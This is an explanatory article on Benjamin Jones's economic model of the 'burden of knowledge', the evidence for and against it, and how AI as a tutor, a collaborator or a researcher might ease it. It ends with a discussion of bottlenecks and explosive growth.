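# Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge and whether AI can lift it

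## What is the burden of knowledge, and how could it slow innovation?

The burden of knowledge is the amount a person must learn before they can add something new to a field. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, built a formal model of it in a 2005 working paper, and the Review of Economic Studies published a revised version in 2009. He proposed that the burden grows as knowledge accumulates. Each new generation of researchers then trains for longer, specializes more narrowly and relies more on teams, and each researcher achieves less. If he is right, a society has to keep adding researchers just to hold its rate of progress steady. The limit in this account is how much one person can learn in a lifetime, which is why the hypothesis matters for what AI could do for research.

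Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, started from two observations, that nobody is born at the knowledge frontier (the edge of existing knowledge in a field, from which new discoveries start) and that this frontier moves. Unlike a machine or a building, the knowledge in a scientist's head can't be handed to a new owner, so each generation has to learn it afresh, at a limited rate and in a limited number of years. Isaac Newton wrote in 1676 that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones added that one must "first climb up their backs", and that the climb gets harder as the body of knowledge grows.

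Jones (2010), in *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, used the number of journal articles as a rough measure of how much there is to learn. Journals worldwide published 941,000 articles in 2006, and the annual number had been growing by 5.5% a year, doubling every 13 years. A researcher who reads a fixed number of articles a year therefore covers a smaller share of them each year. The count exaggerates the problem to the extent that new articles replace old ones, and nobody needs most of the literature to make a discovery. Still, when the amount to learn does rise, researchers can study for longer or learn a narrower field.

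Narrower experts need one another, and Jones illustrated this with the microprocessor, drawing on an account by Malone. Ted Hoff, a researcher at Intel, had been designing circuits on a computer and thought the computer itself could be the model for a new kind of circuit. He worked out the architecture with Stan Mazor, but neither of them really knew how to turn it into a working chip. They could not tell whether the architecture had flaws, and the project began to lag. Malone thought Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who could take the next step. Aspray (1997), in *The Intel 4004 Microprocessor*, also credits Hoff and Faggin and adds two lesser-known contributors, Tadashi Sasaki and Masatoshi Shima. The invention does look like the work of several specialists, but one well-chosen case cannot show that inventors need teams more than they used to, and Jones offered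 it only as motivation.

Economists cared about the burden of knowledge because it might explain why productivity growth stayed flat in the leading economies while employment in research and development rose dramatically, a pattern that a different economist, Charles Jones, showed in 1995. Influential growth models of the time implied that more researchers should mean faster growth. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) discusses the burden of knowledge alongside later work by Bloom and co-authors, who also challenged the assumption that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. In the 2004 draft of his paper, *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, Benjamin Jones reasoned that if steady growth needs ever more research effort, and the world cannot expand that effort forever, productivity growth will slow and eventually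 stop.

### How the model works

Everyone in the model chooses a career at birth. Production workers need no education and earn a wage. Innovators pay for an education up front, then get ideas at random and license them to firms. Each idea raises productivity, X, which is output per production worker. While a patent lasts, the licence fee absorbs all the extra output, so workers gain from an invention only when its patent expires. In equilibrium, the two careers must pay equally well over a lifetime, because otherwise everyone would choose the better one.

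Would-be innovators also decide what to learn. Jones arranged all knowledge on a circle, with electronics along one arc, say, and biochemistry along another. An innovator picks a starting point and learns the stretch next to it. The length of that stretch is the breadth of expertise, b, which runs from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the whole circle). How much there is to learn at each point is the depth of knowledge, D. The innovator therefore learns b times D, at a cost of

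E = (bD)^ε

where E is the cost of education and ε (epsilon) sets how steeply the cost climbs. If ε is 1, learning twice as much costs twice as much. If ε is 2, it costs four times as much. Depth in turn depends on how far the economy has come:

D = X^δ

Here δ (delta) is the rate at which progress adds to what the next generation must learn. If δ is 1, the depth of knowledge grows at the same rate as productivity, and if δ is 2, it grows twice as fast. Jones did not assume that δ is positive, because a new theory may replace or simplify several old ones.

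The published version differs somewhat in its framing. Acemoglu's lecture slides, *Modeling Creativity and Technological Leadership* (2016), reproduce a page of it in which innovators define their specialties within "areas of application", such as airplanes or drugs. Acemoglu also gives a simpler version of the argument. Suppose an invention has to combine ideas from several product lines, and an inventor must master all the earlier steps in each. While the technologies are primitive, one person can master every line. As the steps accumulate, this takes longer, until nobody can do it alone and people have to specialize and pool what they know.

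What remains is how much an innovator achieves. Jones wrote it as

θ = X^χ · L^(−σ) · b^β

where θ (theta) is the amount one innovator adds to the economy's productivity per unit of time, on average. It depends on three things:

- **The state of technology, X^χ.** If χ (chi) is positive, existing knowledge makes researchers more productive, for instance by giving them more ideas to combine. If it is negative, progress makes further progress harder.
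- **Crowding, L^(−σ).** L is the number of people in the same specialty. They partly duplicate one another's work, and σ (sigma) measures how badly. With σ at 0.5, a specialty with four times as many people yields half as much per person.
- **Breadth of expertise, b^β.** Someone who knows more facts, theories and methods has more to build on, and β (beta) measures how much that matters. With β at 0.5, an innovator with a quarter of the breadth is half as productive.

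People form teams because carrying out an idea may take more breadth than the person who had it has. In an example from the 2004 draft, a statistician may be able to develop a new method alone, but an engineer with an idea for a new space shuttle needs help to build it. Suppose an idea spans 0.3 of the circle. A person with a breadth of 0.3 can carry it out alone, while people with a breadth of 0.2 must work in pairs and those with 0.1 in teams of three.

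In Jones's model, narrow expertise hurts growth only through the term b^β, which means that a narrower person has fewer or smaller ideas to begin with. Teamwork adds no further loss because Jones assumed that teams form freely and work instantly. Real teams take effort to assemble and coordinate, so in this respect the model probably understates how much specialization hurts growth.

### From careers to growth

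An innovator keeps buying education until a little more of it would cost as much as it would earn. Given the form of the equations, this comes to a fixed share of lifetime licence income, equal to β/ε. (The result requires ε to be larger than β. Otherwise breadth is so rewarding relative to its cost that everybody learns the whole circle, and the Renaissance man survives.)

A fixed share of a growing income is a growing sum. If productivity and incomes grow at rate g, spending on education also grows at g, and the amount each person learns grows at g/ε. Depth, meanwhile, grows at δ times g. Whatever education fails to keep up with, breadth has to give up:

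growth of b = −(δ − 1/ε) · g

Expertise therefore narrows only if δ > 1/ε, meaning knowledge must deepen faster than people's growing investment in education can match. If ε is 1 and δ is 0.5, for example, people become broader even though there is more to learn every year.

The growth rate follows from adding up what innovators do. Jones looked at a balanced growth path, a state in which productivity and the other main quantities each grow at a constant rate. On that path the number of innovators grows as fast as the population, at rate gL. The contribution of each new innovator changes for three reasons: technology advances, specialties get more crowded, and breadth shrinks or expands. Collecting the terms gives

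g = (1 − σ) · gL / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

Population growth is in the numerator, so long-run growth stops if the population stops growing. Benjamin Jones took this property from Charles Jones's work, and economists call models that have it semi-endogenous. Economists still build on the idea. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), population growth also determines the long-run growth of knowledge, capital and output. The intuition is that a growing population brings both more researchers and a bigger market for what they invent.

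The denominator contains two separate reasons why innovation might get harder. The older explanation, "fishing out", enters through χ. It holds that the easiest ideas are found first, so those that remain are harder to find. Jones (2022), in *Human Capital and Innovation*, describes this as repeated draws from a fixed pool of possible ideas, where a draw counts only if it beats the best one so far. The better the current best, the more draws it takes to beat it, which corresponds to a negative χ. The burden of knowledge enters through the other term, β(δ − 1/ε), which combines how fast expertise is narrowing with how much narrowness hurts.

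Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let the population grow by 2% a year, set σ and β to 0.5, and set ε to 1, the simplified case that Jones uses in his teaching. Then vary χ and δ:

| χ (help from existing knowledge) | δ (how fast depth grows) | Productivity growth per year | Change in breadth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2% | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1% | −1% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.67% | −1.33% |
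| −0.5 | 1 | 0.67% | none |

In the top row, education keeps pace with depth. The numerator is 0.5 × 2%, or 1%, and the denominator is 0.5, so growth is 2%. Raising δ to 2 doubles the denominator to 1 and halves growth to 1%. Breadth then shrinks by 1% a year, so an innovator born 70 years later masters about half the share of the circle that an innovator born today does. The number of innovators grows by 2% a year in both cases, but in the slower economy each new cohort adds about 1% less per person than the previous year's cohort.

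The bottom two rows have identical growth for different reasons. In one, people are becoming narrower, and in the other, good ideas are running out while breadth stays the same. Data on what individual researchers do could distinguish these economies, whereas data on growth and the number of researchers could not. I think this is the main attraction of Jones's approach for economists who want to separate the two explanations.

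The two explanations can both be true, but they differ in what they imply about the ideas still to be found. A rising burden is compatible with a wealth of undiscovered ideas. If χ is 1 in the example, so that existing knowledge is extremely helpful, and breadth stays constant, the denominator falls to zero and growth keeps accelerating, so there is no steady growth rate. With δ at 2 instead, growth is a steady 2%. Jones writes in the 2022 slides that the possibilities may be rich while each individual sees a narrowing share of them.

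### Six predictions

The model has implications for how researchers' lives should change over time and how they should differ between fields at any one time. The working paper lists six:

1. Training lengthens from one generation to the next.
2. Expertise narrows over time, but only if δ > 1/ε.
3. Teams grow over time, under the same condition.
4. Expertise is narrower in fields with deeper knowledge.
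5. Teams are larger in those fields.
6. Training takes equally long in every field.

Jones compared these six predictions with US patent records and found all six patterns. The working paper presents the model and then the data. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones 2009) reverses the order, starting with six facts about inventors and then offering a model in which they can arise together. Fitting facts the author already had is weaker evidence for a model than predicting new ones. The 2004 draft derives the same six predictions, but the order of sections in a paper is a poor guide to the order in which the work was done.

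In Jones's model, people train for the same length of time in every field, which is surprising because some fields have much more to learn. Suppose drug research is twice as deep as aircraft design. If that made it a worse career, newcomers would avoid it, and the remaining drug researchers would duplicate less of each other's work, raising their incomes until the two fields paid the same. A field full of promising ideas would instead attract people until crowding removed its advantage. Because people spend a fixed share of their lifetime income on education, equal incomes lead to equal spending on education. The drug researcher and the aircraft designer therefore learn the same total amount, and since drug research is twice as deep, the drug researcher covers half the breadth. The differences between fields show up entirely in specialization and team size.

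This argument assumes that β and ε are the same in every field, which Jones states but does not test directly. If breadth were more valuable in one field than in others, people in that field would spend a larger share of their income on education, and training would differ across fields.

Jones's model predicts that training lengthens over time whether or not the burden of knowledge is rising. As the economy grows, a good idea reaches a larger market and earns more, so people invest more in education even if there is no more to learn than before. In the basic model this education is only a cost, but an appendix to the working paper adds a version in which learning also takes time, and there the years of training lengthen too. This slows growth further, because extra years of study leave less of a lifetime for innovating.

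Longer training alone is therefore weak evidence that the burden of knowledge is rising. Narrowing expertise is stronger evidence, and the two together are the strongest. If the distance to the frontier of knowledge had stayed the same, people who chose to learn a narrower range of knowledge should have needed less education, not more.

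## Does the evidence show that the burden is rising?

The evidence that the burden of knowledge is rising is fairly good. Whether it explains much of the fall in research productivity (the progress that each unit of research effort yields) is a separate question, because researchers who have to learn more than their predecessors did might lose little by it, since they also have better tools and more ideas to build on. Nobody has shown that the burden explains most of the fall, and research from 2025 and 2026 casts doubt on whether inventors have become less productive at all.

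### Inventors' careers

Jones looked for his six patterns in the roughly 2.1 million patents that the US patent office granted between 1975 and 1999. He measured team size by counting the inventors named on each patent. The mean rose from 1.70 to 2.25 inventors, and teams grew in each of 36 technological fields.

Patents don't give inventors' ages, so Jones wrote a program to look inventors up on AnyBirthday.com, a website that drew on public records. The program found birth dates for about 56,000 of them. To avoid mistaking an experienced inventor for a beginner, he kept only people who first appeared in the data after 1985 and were then between 25 and 35 years old. Their age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade.

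Specialization was harder to observe, so Jones measured how often an inventor's next patent was in a different field from the last, reasoning that narrow experts find it harder to switch. He excluded inventors who worked in teams, because a narrow expert can still change fields by joining other people's projects. Across 414 fields, solo inventors switched about 54% of the time. Between 1975 and 1993, that share fell by roughly three percentage points per decade, a relative decline of about 6%.

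The differences between fields also fit the model. The mean age at first patent was about 29 in 30 of the 36 fields, whereas mean team size ranged from 1.41 for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs. Jones measured how much knowledge lies behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. The higher this count, the larger the team tended to be. Among patents with the highest counts, a one-standard-deviation increase was associated with about one extra inventor, but such an increase was never associated with more than about 0.1 extra years in the age at first patent.

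The age results are the weakest part of the study. Jones had birth dates for only 7.5% of US inventors, and they were not a random sample. He needed a zip code to search the website, and patents included a zip code only if the inventor had not yet assigned the rights to an employer or another organization. The sample therefore leans towards people who were working independently, although the trend remained when he controlled for this. The age limits also weaken the comparison between fields, because field averages cannot differ by much if everyone in the sample is within ten years of the same age. However, Jones got the same result with other age ranges.

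Field switching is an indirect measure of specialization. Some solo inventors may stay in a field because it is going well, not because they know no other field. As teamwork spreads, the people who still work alone may also become a more unusual group.

### Nobel laureates and great inventors

In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) studied 544 Nobel laureates and 286 inventors whom almanacs of technology credit with major advances. The mean age at which they did their great work rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

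Part of this trend comes from an ageing workforce rather than from training, because a profession with more older people will make more of its discoveries at older ages. Scientists are getting older. Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews innovation research in New Things Under the Sun, notes in *Age and the Impact of Innovations* that the share of employed US PhD scientists and engineers aged 40 to 55 fell from about half in 1993 to just under 40% in 2019, and that most of the difference went to people over 55. Jones used census data to estimate that, among the American innovators in his sample, about 40% of the trend came from an ageing population and 60% from a change in when people do their best work.

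Jones estimated that great innovators typically began active research at about age 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000. They did not become more productive later in life to make up for the delay. Nobel laureates were also about four years older when they finished their highest degree at the end of the century than at the start.

Jones used the world wars to check whether training delays people's achievements. Future laureates who were between their first and last degrees when a war broke out finished their doctorates about two years later than otherwise similar people, so they apparently had to make up the training they had missed. Those interrupted by the Second World War also did their great work two to three years later, but the First World War had little effect on when laureates did theirs.

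Longer training is strong evidence of a rising burden only if expertise is also narrowing, which Jones measured in his patent study but not in his study of great innovators. Both studies found a similar delay, with the age at first patent rising by about six years per century, close to the rate among the great innovators.

### A test from Soviet mathematics

As Clancy wrote in *Science as a map of unfamiliar terrain*, all this evidence is correlational. It mostly shows several trends moving together while other things were also changing. Teams may have grown because travel and communication became cheaper, because laboratories need expensive shared equipment, or because people who would once have been thanked in the acknowledgements are now listed as authors. Clancy therefore added to his review a study that comes closer to an experiment.

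In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) used the collapse of the Soviet Union to study this question. Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government rarely let them travel, publish abroad or read foreign journals. Around 1990, decades of their work suddenly became available to everyone else. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet colleague told him that people there had done a lot of work on such questions.

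The sudden release mattered more in some subfields than in others. Agrawal and colleagues ranked 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics by the ratio of Soviet to American papers in the late 1980s. Integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations came top, and the bottom three were geometry, manifolds, and commutative rings and algebras. If the burden of knowledge makes people collaborate, teams outside the Soviet Union should have grown faster in the top three subfields. The authors removed every paper with a Soviet author and compared the number of authors per paper in the 20 years before and after 1990:

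| Subfields | Before 1990 | After 1990 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with the most Soviet work | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Three with the least Soviet work | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Teams grew in both groups, so the effect of the Soviet knowledge is the extra growth in the top row. Agrawal and colleagues estimate it at 8% after allowing for fixed differences between subfields and years. The gap between the two groups was stable from 1971 to 1990, then began to widen. Cheaper communication cannot easily explain this, because email was not confined to subfields such as Fourier analysis.

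Two further results support the proposed mechanism. In a sample of about 1,000 papers from leading journals, authors in the Soviet-heavy subfields began to cite more Soviet work, mainly those in larger teams. Mathematicians in those subfields also became more specialized, publishing in about 7% fewer topics over five years than expected from the trend elsewhere. Among those five years into their careers, the figure was 6%.

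Emigration is the main rival explanation. Many Soviet mathematicians moved to American and European universities after 1990, and the competition for jobs and journal space could have pushed others to team up. Agrawal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with Japanese journals, since there is no record of many Soviet mathematicians moving to Japan. Teams in those journals grew by an extra 7%. Foreign authors were less likely to publish in the Japanese journals that the main citation rankings left out, and there teams grew by about an extra 10%. Agrawal and colleagues still accept that they cannot rule out competition as a factor, since the job market for mathematicians is partly global.

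The main estimate is not very solid, partly because it compares only six subfields, which makes its statistical precision hard to judge. When Agrawal and colleagues counted more subfields as Soviet-heavy, the effect shrank to 4–5%. When they used the full ranking of all 33, it was no longer statistically significant in the main sample, though it still was in the Japanese journals. The gap in the main sample also took about eight years to become significant. That delay makes sense if the effect works through how newcomers train, but it also means other factors had more time in which they could affect the result.

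Agrawal and colleagues estimated that the new knowledge accounts for 24% of the growth of teams in the Soviet-heavy subfields (the extra 8% divided by the total of 33%). They cautioned against treating this as a minimum, given the assumptions behind it. Knowledge that arrives gradually may be easier to absorb, and mathematics has unusually small teams and little equipment. The study is good evidence that more knowledge can cause more teamwork and narrower expertise, but it does not measure whether each mathematician then achieved less.

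### Does new knowledge replace the old?

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Against the burden of knowledge* that knowledge often doesn't accumulate in the way the hypothesis requires. His main example is astronomy. By the fifteenth century, astronomers had to master centuries of measurements and a complicated system of circles upon circles to improve on Ptolemy's Earth-centred model. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, and the next improvement, replacing circular orbits with ellipses, required almost none of that knowledge. Tabarrok thinks there are thousands of such cases, including the move from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's. Eric Gilliam has also argued that new fields can replace old knowledge.

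One reader replied to Tabarrok that Ptolemy is an extreme case. Physics students still begin with Newton, whose theory remains a very good approximation in everyday conditions. Whoever develops a new theory must usually master the old one to show why the new one is better, so only later generations can skip it. The EA Forum post *It seems hard to avoid scientific stagnation* also defends the view that science is cumulative. It argues that research could still keep growing if either the number of researchers rises and they can specialize without limit, or people can hand knowledge over to books, databases and AI without making it less useful for the next discovery.

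Jones's data on laureates offer a rare test of this argument. In physics, the ages at which future laureates finished their doctorates and did their great work fell in the early twentieth century, reached a low in the late 1920s as quantum mechanics was becoming established, and then rose again. Paul Dirac and Albert Einstein both made major contributions at 26. This supports Tabarrok, since a revolution seems to have made the frontier easier to reach. But the effect lasted only a few decades, and Jones found no similar fall in chemistry, medicine or economics. If such revolutions were common, the average age should not have risen by six years over the century.

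Tabarrok also argues that specialization doesn't have to slow anyone down, because people can buy tools that contain other people's knowledge. A software entrepreneur can use a laptop, and a biologist an electron microscope, without knowing how to build one. This is a good objection to the claim that narrower expertise makes researchers less productive. Jones's patent data show that inventors switch fields less, which is evidence that their breadth was falling, but he did not estimate β, the parameter in his model that measures how much breadth matters.

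Tabarrok also argues that academic institutions have decayed. Cautious funders favour incremental work that needs a lot of labour, established researchers review one another's grants, and young people face more hurdles as more of them apply. Any of this could make researchers older, more specialised and more dependent on teams, even if the amount they had to learn had not grown.

Institutional decay probably explains some of the ageing in universities, but it does not fit the rest of the evidence well. Jones found the same trends in patents owned by companies, governments and private individuals, in the US and abroad. Nobel laureates in economics have also become older, though they have had little need for large grants. And there is no obvious reason why institutions would have decayed faster after 1990 in the branches of mathematics where the Soviets were strong.

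According to *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, Clancy's review found fairly strong evidence that researchers start later, specialize more, work in larger teams and cite more earlier work per paper. The evidence on starting later was more mixed for patents, and Jones's own sample was also weakest on that point.

### How much of the fall in research productivity does it explain?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) compares the growth of various technologies with the number of researchers working on them. The density of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but keeping this up now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper estimates that research productivity across the US economy halves every 13 years (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2018).

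Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, concluded that economists largely agree on these facts but disagree about what to call them. Between 1980 and 2008, for example, the US put a roughly constant effort into agricultural research, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. As yields rose from about 100 bushels towards 150, that constant gain became a smaller percentage of the total, so growth slowed from 1.5% a year to 1%. Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas got harder to find, while others would say that the same effort kept producing the same gain.

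Another objection is that progress comes from new kinds of technology and not from improving old ones. Clancy replied that even in medicine, where new kinds of treatment such as antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy have followed one another, saving a year of life has taken more and more clinical trials and research articles. He left open whether this is because each advance is inherently harder or because research institutions have got worse.

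Jones acknowledged that fishing out could produce the same decline. The trends he found in age, teams and field switching are evidence of a burden, but fishing out could also be contributing to the decline.

Jones tried to estimate how much starting later reduced researchers' contributions. He calculated that the typical research worker at the end of the twentieth century contributed only about 30% as much to productivity growth as one at the beginning. Shorter active careers reduced what a great innovator could achieve over a lifetime by about 30%. Jones described this as nearly half of the overall decline, comparing the 30% loss with the total loss of 70%. But losses of this kind multiply. A 30% cut takes 100 to 70, and other causes must then remove more than half of that to reach 30. On a logarithmic scale, later starts account for about 30% of the decline. Even that estimate assumes that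 ordinary researchers changed as much as great innovators did, and that the burden caused the entire delay. On the other hand, it leaves out any harm from narrower expertise.

Jones also linked team size to a fall of about 50% in the number of patents per US research worker since 1975. Inventors filed about as often as before, but more of them shared each patent. US teams grew by 17% per decade, or about 45% over the period, which would reduce patents per inventor by about 30%. Larger teams could therefore explain much of the fall, but not all.

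Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute that research productivity has fallen. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had increased. Firms' growth, after accounting for their patents, had declined. In *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* (Asterisk, 2025), Karthik Tadepalli built on an earlier version of this work to argue that researchers are as inventive as ever and that markets have become worse at rewarding the firms with the best ideas. If farmers don't buy a better seed, for example, crop yields stagnate however good the research was.

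To test whether firms are simply patenting smaller ideas, Fort and colleagues counted breakthrough patents, defined as those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Firms now produce three times as many breakthroughs per research dollar as in 1977. But the stock market value of the average patent has fallen. Tadepalli takes this as a sign that markets reward good technology less, though the value would also fall if the inventions were less useful.

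His explanation fits Bloom and colleagues' evidence on crop yields better than their evidence on transistors. Seeds have to reach farmers before they can raise yields, so a badly functioning market could hold yields back. But transistor density measures what engineers can build, and a badly functioning market cannot easily explain why each doubling needs so many more engineers.

The results measure something different from Jones's figure for patents per research worker, which they also seem to contradict. Jones divided national totals, which large firms dominate, and his data ended in the 1990s. Tadepalli's figures include the average of each firm's ratio, which gives a small firm as much weight as a large one.

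If Fort and colleagues are right, the burden of knowledge is unlikely to be a main reason for slow US productivity growth since the late 1970s. But the burden could still be rising if inventors are starting later and specializing more, while better tools and a larger stock of ideas make up for what they lose. In that case, progress would be faster without the burden.

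## How could AI lift the burden, and what would still hold research back?

AI could lift the burden of knowledge by teaching people faster, supplying expertise they lack, or doing the research itself. A better tutor would probably help least, because growth stays higher only while the tutor keeps improving. An AI researcher could make the burden irrelevant, since its developers can copy what it has learned, while every person has to learn from scratch. The tasks AI cannot do or speed up, such as waiting for the results of a drug trial, would then set the pace of research.

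Jones described several ways to escape the burden in 2005, long before modern AI. Existing knowledge might become so useful (a large χ in his model) that each researcher achieves more despite having more to learn. He saw little sign of this in the twentieth century, but he thought this could change. A scientific revolution might also reduce the depth of knowledge by simplifying what people have to learn.

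Jones's other suggestion was better teaching. If each generation could pass on its knowledge faster, improvements in teaching might outpace the growth of knowledge, so teachers' pay and curriculum design could matter for long-run economic growth. However, he thought human physiology probably limits how fast people can learn.

### AI as a tutor

Jones's model has no AI in it, so the following extension is this reference's own. Let AI divide the cost of learning by a factor a:

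E = (bD/a)^ε

If a is 2, people can learn twice as much for the same money.

Suppose a doubles once and then stays there. New innovators still spend the same share of their lifetime income on education, so their breadth doubles. With β at 0.5, each becomes about 41% more productive. Productivity then grows faster for a while, but this also deepens knowledge faster, which reduces the gain in breadth. Eventually growth returns to its old rate. With the numbers used earlier (gL = 2%, σ = χ = β = 0.5, ε = 1 and δ = 2), the economy ends up about 41% more productive than it would otherwise have been, but still grows by 1% a year.

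For a lasting effect on growth, a has to keep rising. If it rises at rate ga, breadth changes as follows:

growth of b = ga − (δ − 1/ε) · g

Putting this into Jones's derivation gives

g = [(1 − σ) · gL + β · ga] / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

which is the original growth formula with β · ga added to the numerator. If ga is 1%, the numerator rises from 1% to 1.5% while the denominator stays at 1, so growth rises from 1% to 1.5%. Breadth still shrinks, but by 0.5% a year instead of 1%. If ga is 2%, growth is 2% and breadth holds steady. Growth also no longer depends entirely on a rising population. With gL at zero and ga at 1%, productivity still grows by 0.5% a year.

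A tutor probably couldn't keep this up forever, because of the limits on human learning that Jones mentioned. Once people have learned the whole circle of knowledge, cheaper learning saves them money but can't broaden their knowledge further. In the model, people choose their education once, so only newcomers would benefit and the gains would arrive slowly. In practice, established researchers could use a tutor too.

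### AI as a collaborator

AI could also supply knowledge that the researcher never learns. In *AI in Research & Development*, a recorded San Francisco Fed talk from April 2026, Jones compared research to walking down a corridor of closed doors, where people mostly try the doors near their own expertise. He cited work in Nature by Hill and co-authors, who found that the further scientists and inventors moved from their previous topics, the less impact their new work had. This penalty was larger in the 2010s than in the 1970s. These findings are more direct evidence of the drawbacks of narrow expertise than Jones's patent study provided.

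Large language models are trained on a wide range of text from every field, so they can combine ideas that no single person has mastered. More specialized systems can also search beyond the possibilities researchers already know. Google DeepMind's GNoME, trained on known stable materials, suggested about ten times as many new ones.

How much an AI collaborator helps depends on what it does. In Jones's 2005 model, researchers can team up without difficulty, so an AI that only helped carry out people's ideas would add nothing to growth, though in practice it would help somewhat. AI would help more if it enabled specialized researchers to have the ideas that someone with broader knowledge would have had.

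Jones expects human teams to become smaller, other things being equal, as AI fills the gaps in people's expertise. In the San Francisco Fed talk he contrasted the Wright brothers with the makers of a modern airliner, who need 30 PhD disciplines for the jet engines alone. But he warned that AI's mistakes are hardest to spot outside one's own field. An economist can discuss quantum mechanics with a chatbot without being able to tell whether its answers are right. People would then have to learn enough to check the work, which would bring back some of the burden. This matters less where a computer can check the work, as with formal proofs and much software.

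### AI as a researcher

Jones's argument starts from the fact that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge, but a new copy of an AI model starts with everything the original learned in training. If AI did all the research, the length of human training and the breadth of human expertise would stop mattering. Population growth would also matter less, because a richer economy could build more computers to do research.

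In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy explains the consequences using a simplified version of a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. If each step of technological progress takes twice as much research as the last but lets the economy build ten times as many robot researchers, each step takes a fifth as long as the one before. After a step that takes a century, the next takes 20 years and the one after that takes four.

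This acceleration disappears if people still have to do some essential tasks. Suppose robots take over 2.3% of the remaining human tasks each year, while the population grows by 0.7%. The number of people available for each remaining task then grows by 3% a year and doubles in about 23 years. Each step needs twice as much work as the last, so each takes about 23 years, whether robots do 1% of the tasks or 99%.

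Unless automation reaches 100%, growth here depends on how fast it spreads, not on how far it has already gone. Similarly, the tutor affects growth only while it keeps improving.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much faster research would go for the same money if AI improved. He divides research into tasks and argues that the answer depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how badly the slowest tasks hold up the rest. In simplified notation, his formula is

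progress per dollar ∝ [s · m^k + (1 − s) · h^k]^(−1/k)

where s is the share of tasks that machines do, m is the cost of a unit of work from a machine, and h is the cost of a unit of work from a person. The strength of bottlenecks is k, which lies between 0 and 1. The higher it is, the less a surplus of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. (Jones writes the bottleneck parameter as θ, a letter that has a different meaning in his earlier model, and k equals θ/(θ − 1).)

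In his main example, k is ½, and machines do half the tasks but account for only a third of the spending. This implies that machine work costs a quarter as much as human work. If h is 1 and m is 0.25, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.75. If the machines became infinitely productive, their work would be free and the expression would fall to 0.5. Since progress depends on the inverse square of the expression, research would then be (0.75/0.5)², or 2.25, times as fast.

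Infinitely good machines therefore only slightly more than double the pace, because people still have to do the other half of the work. To speed research up further, AI has to take over some of the human tasks:

| Share of current human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Jones gives the figures for none, 25% and 90%, and the figure for 50% follows from the same formula. He defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. In this example, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks to achieve that, however intelligent it was. Even taking over every human task wouldn't be enough if AI were only as cost-effective as today's research machines, because the speed-up would again be 2.25 times.

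Even these limits may be too generous, because much of the spending on "machines" goes on microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks and none of the human ones, infinite intelligence would make research just 1.44 times as fast. The figures also describe only the initial effect. Some of the speed-up will fade if each advance makes the next one harder, as seems to happen with computer chips.

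Jones thinks superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. Drug development and particle physics might speed up only modestly, because they depend heavily on experiments.

Jones chose ½ for k based on a 2019 study in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor examined teams in hundreds of fields. They found bottlenecks in every field, and ½ is roughly the value for the median one. But they studied how results depend on the mix of people in a team, so their findings can't show whether AI and people depend on each other to the same degree.

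Jones's other evidence comes from computers. The calculations for one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and take his computer a minute, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. In the San Francisco Fed talk, he added that computers now do about 10^17 times as many calculations per dollar as they did five decades ago, while productivity in the whole economy has roughly tripled. He summed this up as "Bottlenecks kill infinities". This is good evidence that faster calculation is not enough. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, because Jones's formula implies that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than its speed at a few of them.

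The economist Bronwyn Hall wrote the published comment on Jones's paper. According to Jones, Hall (2025) discusses particle physics, where computing transformed several key tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. New tools can create new work for people, so even if AI takes over many of today's research tasks, the human share of the work might fall by much less.

Bottlenecks also exist outside research. If some industries improve very quickly and others barely improve, the slow ones come to dominate the economy and hold back overall growth. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, cite a model by Charles Jones and Tonetti in which automation eventually accelerates growth, but only gradually. Output is 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% above after 40.

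Even an acceleration much smaller than tenfold would matter. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's level, rather than about 15 times.

### Could growth become explosive?

Clancy makes a similar argument about the whole path from scientific theory to a usable product. In a May 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he imagined an invention that requires 1,000 tasks, which 1,000 people complete in a year. Each new invention takes 10% more effort than the last. To keep producing one invention a year, society needs 10% more people each year, or 5% more people if machines also take over 5% of the tasks. Clancy thinks this describes most of the twentieth century fairly well.

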